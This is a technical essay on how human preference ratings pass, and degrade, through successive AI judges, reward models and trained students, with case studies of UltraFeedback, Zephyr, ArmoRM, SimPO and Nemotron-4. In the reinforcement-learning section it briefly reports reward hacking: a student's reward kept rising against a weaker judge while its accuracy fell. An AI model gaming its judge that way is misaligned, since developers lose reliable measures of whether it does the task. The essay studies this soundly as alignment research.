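# Tracing human values through successive generations of AI judges and trained models

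## How human judgments pass through chains of AI judges

Developers train large language models partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt, asking which they prefer, and using the replies to adjust the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, then optimize the language model against the second model's scores. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have an AI model make them instead. That model learned what to prefer from earlier human comparisons, or from another model that had learned from them. After several rounds, the preferences used to train a new model may come originally from people who never saw any of its answers. Its developer may not know who those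 people were or how much of their judgment remains.

### The links of the chain

The chain starts with raters, the people a developer pays or asks to say which of two or more answers is better. Their choices, stored with the prompts and answers, form preference data. A model's choices also count as preference data, which makes it difficult to trace human values. The developer uses this data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A reward model is one kind of AI judge, which is any model that scores or ranks answers in place of a person. A general-purpose chatbot instructed to pick the better answer is another.

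The judge then acts as a teacher by labeling or scoring a large batch of new answers. The developer trains a student model on the results, starting from a base model that has tendencies of its own. One generation is complete when the developer uses the student as the next judge. A model's lineage consists of all the models, datasets and people that its training derives from.

Parts of this pattern appear in public pipelines such as UltraFeedback and Nemotron-4, and in current commercial practice. In a January 2026 post about the document setting out the values it intends for its model Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train future versions of Claude. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind call judging by a previous-generation model a natural way for work towards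 artificial general intelligence to proceed.

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under the model. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore offers guarantees about recovering the true scores only up to an added constant.

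### Three ways to train the student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model, the student, to imitate example answers. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains that this is the same next-word prediction as in a model's initial training, on a smaller and better dataset. For each word of an example, training raises the probability that the student assigns to that word given the words before it. The judge influences SFT by choosing the examples. The developer samples several answers to a prompt and keeps only the one the judge ranks highest. The student imitates that answer and gets no information about how narrowly the others lost.

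Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. To score an answer, DPO divides the probability the student now assigns to it by the probability the student assigned before training, takes the logarithm and multiplies by a constant, β. This score replaces s in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A small β lets the student move far from its starting point. The procedure is the same whether the pairs came from raters or from a judge.

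Reinforcement learning needs no fixed examples. The student writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The student therefore produces answers unlike any that the raters compared, and training rewards it for answers that the judge overrates. Kenton and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems, where they could check the final answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The student's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer.

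### How a 60–40 split becomes unanimous

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. A well-fitted reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap to a probability of 0.6. Anyone can therefore still recover the raters' 60-40 split from the scores at this stage.

The developer now has the reward model label this pair for the next generation. If the rule is "choose the higher score", the label is A every time. A 51–49 split among the raters would have produced the same labels as a 99–1 split. When a new reward model is trained on these labels, the gap between its two scores has no finite best value, because a larger gap always fits unanimous data better. Lambert notes that developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. In practice, then, the gap stops growing at a point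 that depends on the training schedule and no longer on the raters.

A judge that samples its labels instead picks answer A with probability 0.6, so about 600 labels in a thousand favor A, and the next reward model again learns a gap close to 0.405. With only ten labels, the split could easily be 7–3 by chance, which implies a gap of 0.85. Passing on the probability itself avoids this sampling error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes AI labelers that do this by keeping the probabilities a model assigns to the two options as a "soft" label, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Kenton and colleagues ran their judge eight times on each answer and averaged the votes, so six votes out of eight became a reward of 0.75. In one dataset used in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), ten reward models each vote for the answer they score higher, and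 the share of votes becomes the label. Each vote is all-or-nothing, but the label can still reflect disagreement among the models.

Lambert reports that judges now more commonly write out their reasoning and then select one answer. Each such verdict is a hard label. Running the judge repeatedly gives the fraction of runs that chose each answer, but this measures how unstable the judge is, which may not match how divided the raters were. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, had a judge check each of 1,000 responses against a list of requirements 16 times. All 16 runs agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses.

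The student's answers sharpen even when the labels are perfectly faithful. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that when a share p of raters prefers an answer, the ideal result of DPO or of the usual reinforcement learning is to produce that answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times p raised to the power 1/β. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, and with A and B equally likely at the start, a 60–40 split among raters becomes odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the student writes A 98.3% of the time. The original split survives only in the DPO score, which multiplies the log-ratio by β and still shows a gap of 0.405. A developer can recover the raters' division by using that score as the next judge, but not by training on the student's favorite answers.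 *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which minority opinions disappear, "preference collapse". *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the narrowing that comes from endless retraining on one fixed reward.

How much it matters that a judge drops a minority view depends on why raters disagree. In the conversations that *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) examines, all five human annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, but add that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, and the judge always picks A. If the other 40 were careless, the judge has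 removed noise, but if they were a group with different values, it has removed those values from what later generations learn. The 60–40 total is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires records of how each rater voted, ideally with repeat votes.

### Agreement over several generations

A second calculation tracks how often each judge matches the human label on a pair. Suppose the first judge matches it 80% of the time. This is realistic, since two AI judges in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) matched 82.2% and 81.9% of 320 human labels, though they were classifying chatbot replies rather than choosing between them. Suppose also that each later judge matches its predecessor 90% of the time, and that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions.

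The second judge matches the human label if the first judge was right and the second copied it (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed with it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total of 74%. The same calculation for the third judge gives 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 69.2%. The margin over a coin flip shrinks by a fifth at every link, from 30 points to 24 to 19.2, and by the eleventh judge, agreement with the humans is down to 53.2%. Engineers call this a chain of noisy channels. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) gives the general formula, in which m links that each err with probability p act like a single link with error (1 − (1 − 2p)^m)/2.

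Real judges break both assumptions. The second judge differs from the first on 10% of pairs. Its agreement with the humans falls to 70% if the first judge got all of those pairs right, and rises to 90% if the first judge got them all wrong. Judges also make more errors on pairs where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge using a two-way scale matched the winning human label 80% of the time when three or four of the five annotators shared it, and 75.5% when only two did. Published agreement figures sometimes leave out the hard cases. For example, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested AI labeling of summaries only on pairs where annotators had expressed a confident preference.

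The calculation underestimates students when the judge's errors are purely random. Suppose every rater prefers A in a given pair, and a judge flips 20% of its labels at random. A student trained on many such labels learns an 80–20 split, so it still ranks A first, and it labels A every time if it picks the higher score. Li and colleagues point out that unbiased noise cancels out over many training updates, while systematic bias accumulates. For example, a judge that favors long answers pushes every label toward the longer answer, so collecting more labels does not help.

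In an example of accumulation, they trained a judge to infer what a user had implicitly asked for and grade answers accordingly, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual critiques looked plausible throughout. This is an example of drift, a change in a model's judgments or traits from one generation to the next. A trait is any measurable tendency, such as a stated preference or a habit of agreeing with users.

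Comparing one judge with another is a poor way to detect drift, because judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges would. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91–93% accurate, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, when grading factual answers, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family. A teacher model grading its own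 student is close to the worst case. Successive generations can therefore agree closely while the whole chain drifts away from the human raters, and detecting that drift requires checking the judges against human labels.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any chain of this kind can carry. Write H for the original human ratings, J for the judge trained on them, L for the labels that the judge produces, and S for the student trained on those labels. If S receives information about H only through L, and L only through J, then

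I(H; S) ≤ I(H; L) ≤ I(H; J)

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. This inequality, called the data processing inequality, means that a later model cannot hold more information about the original ratings than the link it learned them from. For example, with the judge that always picks the higher score, J contains the size of the majority but L does not, so no method of training on L can restore it.

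For the agreement example, assuming that A and B are equally common as human labels, the loss per pair looks like this:

| Judge | Agreement with human label | Information about human label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| Second | 74% | 0.173 bits |
| Third | 69.2% | 0.109 bits |
| Eleventh | 53.2% | 0.003 bits |

*Testing Information Causality for General Quantum Communication Protocols* (2013), a physics paper, gives a tighter bound, under which a two-way link with 90% agreement passes on at most 64% of the information that reaches it. The numbers fall within this bound.

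The inequality limits information about human judgments but not agreement with them. A judge that is wrong on 90% of pairs provides as much information as one that is right on 90%, because anyone who knows it is usually wrong can reverse its verdicts. Similarly, the student that averaged away random flips came to agree more with the human judgments by making better use of the information already in its labels.

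The bound also depends on the condition "only through L". Li and colleagues extend it to training with an outside signal E, which in the notation above gives I(H; S) ≤ I(H; L) + I(H; E | L). The extra term is whatever E reveals about the ratings beyond what the labels reveal. New human ratings would count as an outside signal, and so, plausibly, would the student's base model, since the human writing in its training data reflects many of the raters' tastes. A student could therefore end up closer to the raters than its teacher was, without any of the improvement coming from the raters.

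The bound does not apply to a separately kept record, because the record never passes through a judge that could degrade it. If the developer saved the original 60–40 vote in a file, an auditor can compare the newest model with that file ten generations later.

### What an audit can ask

An audit of a chain must establish who the human sources were, how much of their judgment survives, and what came from elsewhere. Auditors can use provenance records or attribution. A provenance record is written when someone makes the data or the model, and documents who and what produced it. Attribution estimates after the fact which data, models or people caused a behavior.

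Identifying the people behind a score depends mostly on records. Any 60 raters out of 100 produce the same gap of 0.405, so the score cannot be used to tell which 60 they were. If people also wrote rules for the AI judge, they belong in the record alongside any raters. Patel observes that in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers according to written principles, human oversight moves from labeling individual examples to defining general rules.

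Showing that a human judgment survived requires attribution, because a later model can agree with the raters without their ratings having caused the agreement. The ratings had an effect only if different ratings would have produced a different model. In the 60–40 example, if one of the 60 raters had switched to B, the fitted gap would have been 0.364, and a judge that samples its labels would have passed on a 59–41 split. A judge that always picks the higher score would have produced the same labels as before, and eleven raters would have had to switch before its label changed to B. A fully documented rater in the majority can therefore have had no effect on that pair beyond the first judge.

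Identifying the other influences on a model takes both records and inference from its behavior. A good record lists the known influences, which are often mixed. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how the original Constitutional AI work combined a model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. But records omit influences that nobody noticed, such as a judge's preference for long answers or a tendency inherited from the base model. Auditors have to infer these from behavior, which is much easier when they have the original ratings for comparison.

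## UltraFeedback and Nemotron-4: where the human raters drop out of the record

Two pipelines from 2023 and 2024 show how far an auditor can get with published records alone. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored other models' answers, and researchers reused it in several later models and judges. Nemotron-4 340B is a model family that NVIDIA aligned mostly with synthetic data (text written by models). Newer models have replaced both, but the methods remained in use, and Olmo 3 used a later version of UltraFeedback's. Both projects documented their models and datasets unusually well but were much less even in documenting the people involved.

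### What OpenAI published about its raters

UltraFeedback's judge was GPT-4, so tracing its human sources starts with the people whose ratings trained GPT-4. OpenAI had described such people once before, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, released in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers for a set of 33,000. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The paper thanks them by name in its acknowledgments.

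Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that training had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general. To test how far those preferences generalized, they asked labelers who had produced no training data to compare answers. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did, but the researchers cautioned that broader groups of users might differ.

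A year later, OpenAI stopped publishing this kind of detail. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI withheld further details of how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. Some of the 40 InstructGPT contractors may have rated answers for GPT-4, or OpenAI may have reused their old comparisons, but outsiders cannot check either possibility. OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with third parties. The records may therefore exist, but outsiders could not use them to audit the models that learned from GPT-4.

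### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate answers to 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, for a total of 255,864 answers. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a written description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for every score.

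GPT-4 also shaped the answers it scored. It was one of the 17 models in the pool, so if the models were drawn at random, it would have scored one of its own answers on about 15,000 prompts. To vary the answers, the researchers gave the answering models written principles to follow. They wrote one principle for each criterion by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more.

The researchers who designed the scoring rules are the only people in this process whom a reader can identify. The ShareGPT users are anonymous. Three undergraduate and graduate students checked GPT-4's verdicts on 400 pairs, only 100 of which came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options, including a tie. The students agreed with each other about 56% of the time on average, so GPT-4 matched any one student about as well as another student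 did. On reasoning questions, though, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the students did. When an expert worked out which answers were correct, the result closely matched the students' verdicts and not GPT-4's.

Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of how well GPT-4's scores predict human choices. They trained a reward model on those scores alone and tested it on four datasets of human preferences. On average, it picked the answer people had preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding three human preference datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but the improvement came almost entirely on test questions from those three datasets. On the fourth, which was not in the training data, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%.

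Perhaps GPT-4's scores already captured the preferences that different groups of raters share, and the human datasets mainly added the habits of their own raters. If so, UltraFeedback retained a good deal of human judgment. But the test compares GPT-4's scores with the choices of people other than the raters GPT-4 learned from, so it cannot identify those raters.

The first student in this chain was Zephyr, a small chatbot from Hugging Face. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open base model. They first trained it to imitate about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had generated, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. To make the preference pairs, they averaged each answer's four scores, took the answer with the highest average as "chosen", and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected".

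This step discarded much of what GPT-4 had recorded. Suppose the four answers to a prompt average 4.5, 4.25, 4 and 2. The rejected answer might be the 4.25 or the 2, and the label is the same either way. Averaging also hides the reason for a low score: an answer with three 5s and a 1 for honesty gets the same 4 as an answer with four 4s. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback, and Zephyr's method keeps at most one per prompt, or about 19% of them.

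Tunstall and colleagues wrote that their approach "requires no human annotation". This is true of their own work, but Zephyr still depended on the human raters who helped train GPT-4 and the people who wrote the prompts. Zephyr's main chat tests also required no human annotation, because GPT-4 was again the judge. On one of them, MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Zephyr 7.34 out of 10 and Llama 2 Chat 70B 6.86, although the Llama model was ten times larger and Meta had trained it on a large amount of human feedback. On the other, AlpacaEval, the Llama model scored higher. Since Zephyr had learned from GPT-4's scores, a high mark from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people would like its answers.

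### ArmoRM and SimPO

UltraFeedback also helped to train new judges. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model designed to avoid losing information as Zephyr's pairing step does. ArmoRM learns to predict the original ratings, not just which answer won. It learned 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, honesty and code style, from eight datasets.

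These datasets contain about 585,000 examples. UltraFeedback is the largest, with 240,000. HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset rated by 200 annotators in the United States, supplies 35,000, or 6%, and BeaverTails, a dataset of human safety judgments, supplies 30,000. AI judges rated most of the rest, so ArmoRM combines some human judgment with far more AI judgment.

The design keeps the two partly separate. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept two helpfulness scores because different judges had produced them under different rules. To get a single number, ArmoRM weights the 19 scores according to the prompt:

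R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

Here rᵢ is one of the scores, gᵢ(x) is its weight for prompt x, and the subtraction removes each score's tendency to rise with length. The measure of length, r_verbosity, comes from HelpSteer's human annotators, so their ratings correct the scores learned from GPT-4.

If ArmoRM gives a weight of 0.5 to UltraFeedback's helpfulness score and 0.2 to HelpSteer's, an auditor can see that the score learned from GPT-4 counts for more. The comparison is only approximate, because all 19 scores are computed from the internal features of an earlier reward model, which had its own training data, and because ArmoRM learned the weights from about a million further preference pairs. Those pairs include 340,000 from UltraFeedback and 93,000 that record votes by members of an online community. Nobody has a list of all the people behind this data.

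On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and GPT-4 Turbo 84.2. Wang, Xiong and colleagues suggested that ArmoRM could replace GPT-4 in many annotation jobs at lower cost, and it soon did. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no copy of the original model for comparison. In one set of experiments, Meng, Xia and Chen took the prompts from UltraFeedback, had Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct write five new answers to each, and used a judge model to pick the best and the worst. The judge was PairRM at first and later ArmoRM.

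Because they published results for both judges, the effect of the switch is visible. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with an adjustment for answer length:

| Training method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Changing the judge raised the win rate by 8 or 9 points, while changing the training method raised it by 4 to 6. The researchers also adjusted SimPO's training settings, so the judge may not account for all of SimPO's gain. The choice of judge is therefore a major part of any record of how the model was made. But GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, and ArmoRM was trained largely on GPT-4's scores, so some of the gain may be a closer match to GPT-4's scoring.

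The evidence that people liked the results is better. Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM to train a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B and entered it in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It rose from 36th place to 25th and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. We can't tell from these votes which of the model's human sources deserve credit for users' approval.

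The starting model was one such source. Meng and colleagues called their starting Llama 3 and Mistral chatbots "more opaque" than base models because the developers had not disclosed how they trained the chatbots on human feedback. Meta reported using 10 million examples for Llama 3's fine-tuning and preference training but gave no further details. Since Llama generated all five candidate answers, ArmoRM could only choose among answers that Meta's training had already shaped. The finished model therefore reflects at least two groups of undocumented raters, GPT-4's through ArmoRM and Meta's through the starting model.

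### The HelpSteer2 annotators

Much more is known about the raters at the start of NVIDIA's pipeline. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had a commercial reason to hire people for *HelpSteer2*. They wanted a dataset that any company could use. Datasets built on GPT-4's output were effective, but providers' terms of use forbade customers from using that output to develop competing models.

The researchers recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States, again through Scale AI. The annotators were fluent in English but not expected to know other languages or programming, so the researchers removed non-English prompts and most prompts containing code. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT. Each prompt had two answers, and models wrote about 94% of the answers, mostly earlier NVIDIA models. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and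 verbosity. The researchers published the annotators' full instructions.

At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. For example, if five people rated an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the researchers would remove the two lowest ratings from the dataset, raising the average from 2.2 to 3.3. Scale AI also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Overall, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

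Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after these improvements and 0.791 after the last filter. Part of the early rise was a real gain in quality from clearer instructions, but part of it follows automatically from discarding ratings that disagree. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that some differences reflect "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" and not misunderstandings, and set their threshold with this in mind. Even so, human reviewers and simple filters removed some minority opinions before any AI judge was involved, so the most careful record of raters in either chain describes a group that its managers had selected partly for agreeing with one another.

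The final dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 rated answers. NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scored 92.0 on RewardBench, higher than any other model at the time.

### How NVIDIA turned 20,000 human examples into a chatbot

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. The human part was about 20,000 examples, of which 10,000 were for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 were the HelpSteer2 prompts with rated answers. The main training stages used about 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general ones, and sets of 160,000 and 300,000 preference pairs. If these do not overlap, 20,000 is about 1.4% of the total, which is consistent with the reported share.

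The synthetic data came from several models in turn. In the first round, NVIDIA used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, to generate conversations and preference data. NVIDIA used this data to align an early version of its own base model, and the result, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, outperformed Mixtral. In the second round, Interm-1-Instruct generated the data for the next model, 340B-Interm-2-Chat. NVIDIA kept training its base model throughout, so each round also started with a stronger base model.

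NVIDIA concluded that a teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model" and attributed the gains to both better base models and better data. It chose Mixtral for the first round because the model was strong and had a permissive license. That round brought in the judgments of whoever had helped align Mixtral, but NVIDIA's account of the pipeline does not cover those people.

Models also took over much of the users' role. Mixtral wrote many of the prompts, and in the synthetic conversations one model alternated between playing the assistant and a user with an assigned personality. The reward model then scored each conversation, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold. Some questions were real, drawn from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. On average, these were harder than the synthetic ones.

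To label preference pairs, NVIDIA used correct answers or automatic checks where these existed, as in mathematics. For other prompts, it first used a language model as a judge. The model compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and NVIDIA kept only the pairs where the model chose the same answer both times. On the RewardBench category with the hardest comparisons, this judge was right 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 87% of the time, so NVIDIA switched to it for later versions of the data.

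The switch gave the HelpSteer2 annotators far more influence than their share of the data suggests. The reward model learned from about 10,000 human-rated pairs. It then ranked most of the preference data, including the final set of 300,000 pairs, about 30 for each human-rated pair. It also filtered the conversations. A quirk in the human ratings could therefore have affected much of Nemotron-4's training, even though over 98% of the data was synthetic.

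NVIDIA's training method also kept more information from the judge's scores than Zephyr's did. NVIDIA found that DPO made the model unlearn good answers that had lost narrowly, because DPO ignores how close the two answers were. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, trains the student so that the gap between its own scores for two answers matches the gap between the reward model's scores. The student therefore learns an estimate of how much better one answer is, which is weak evidence of how many annotators would have preferred it. NVIDIA ran three iterations of this method to produce the final chatbot, and a team of trained annotators then rated its answers to 136 prompts.

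HelpSteer2 is public, so an auditor can still compare the final model with the human ratings. The fairest test would use the roughly 530 prompts (5%) that the researchers set aside for validation, because the reward model did not train on them. UltraFeedback is public too, but comparing a model with it measures only agreement with GPT-4.

### Both chains, link by link

| Link | Judge | Human source | What is documented | What is missing |
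|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of GPT-4 | Not disclosed | OpenAI's raters | Use of human feedback | Raters' number, selection and agreement |
| GPT-4 to UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Authors of the scoring rules; prompt writers; three students who checked 400 pairs | Prompts, models, criteria, scores | The people whose preferences GPT-4 learned |
| UltraFeedback to Zephyr | GPT-4, through stored scores | No new raters | Rule for making pairs; training settings | Human ratings of the result on the main chat tests |
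| UltraFeedback and other data to ArmoRM | GPT-4, other AI judges and people | 200 HelpSteer annotators; raters for other datasets | Datasets and their sizes | Each group's influence on the final score |
| ArmoRM to SimPO models | ArmoRM | No new raters for the labels; Chatbot Arena voters for one result | Sampling method; effect of changing the judge | Raters behind the starting models |
| HelpSteer2 to Nemotron reward model | People | About 1,000 US annotators | Recruitment, instructions, agreement, filtering | How many excluded ratings were sincere minority views |
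| Mixtral to Interm-1 to Interm-2 | A language model, later the reward model | HelpSteer2 annotators; raters behind Mixtral | Order of the models; reason for changing judge | Raters behind Mixtral; which judge labeled which round |
| Final Nemotron-4 340B Instruct | Mostly the reward model | HelpSteer2 annotators; evaluators for 136 prompts | Size of each training stage; training method | How much the annotators changed the final model |

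### Later use of the same judges

Later papers can leave out where a judge's training data came from, even when the original paper is clear about it. Wang, Dong and colleagues listed ArmoRM among reward models trained on data from GPT-4. A year later, *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) used ArmoRM to choose between rewritten versions of a text and described it as learning "from human feedback". That is true of the HelpSteer portion of the data, but the description doesn't reveal that GPT-4 supplied the largest set of ratings. Someone tracing the rewriting system's values would have to consult the appendix of the ArmoRM paper to find that out.

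The chain has also grown longer. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a newer and smaller Meta model. The researchers took prompts from HelpSteer2, generated two new answers to each, and used combinations of ArmoRM's scores to decide which was better. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated answers to these prompts, but the experiment took its preferences from ArmoRM. The researchers also used ArmoRM to evaluate the trained models, on five scores, three of which they had not used in training.

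Commercial developers such as Anthropic now use their own models as judges. To trace Claude's rankings back to people, readers would need the kind of detail that OpenAI published for InstructGPT and NVIDIA published for HelpSteer2, for each earlier Claude model whose judgments were used to train the next.

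## Reward models given the same human ratings but built on different base models

Developers usually build a judge from an existing language model. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on preference data. The ratings adjust a model that has already learned from other text. If that earlier learning includes values, two developers who start from different models could use identical ratings and still end up with judges that disagree. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens and traced the difference to pretraining, before any rater was involved.

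### Scoring every word as an answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers start with a question that calls for a one-word value judgment, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They submit every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer and rank the tokens by the judge's score. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. Because the ranking covers every token, it does not depend on which answers the researchers thought of trying. The method is impractical for longer answers, since even two-token answers would require about 16 billion scores for Llama 3.

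The 2025 work included two judges that one developer trained on the same preference data. The judge built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". To test whether this was a coincidence, Christian and colleagues' follow-up used ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. One was ArmoRM, the judge behind the SimPO models. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

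The researchers turned the word rankings into a measure of values using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "friends"). Another covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each judge and question, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

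Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based judges did. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A judge that gave "love" a high score whatever the question would not produce this reversal. The effect sizes, measured as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups of judges overlap a good deal. For two bell-shaped distributions, an effect of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

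The difference is clearer at the top of the ranking, which has the most influence on a student. The ten best-scoring tokens for Gemma-based judges included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based judges, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families had more communion than agency words in the top ten, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based judges.

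The results for the moral list are harder to interpret. For "best" questions, Llama-based judges ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based judges ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. For "worst" questions, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that some of them reflect a judge's tendency to score certain words highly for either question rather than what it treats as good.

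### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models' word probabilities before any training as judges. They compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns that appear in both models' token lists. Llama gave better ranks to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in the chat versions and in the pretrained versions, which had learned only to predict text.

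They also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward. The comparison that DPO makes between a student before and after training works for any two models, even if neither descends from the other:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₁(y | x) and π₂(y | x) are the probabilities that the first and second models answer question x with y. The constant c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it does not affect how the answers rank. An answer has a high implicit reward if the second model is much more likely to give it than the first. With Gemma first and Llama second, ideal reinforcement learning on this reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

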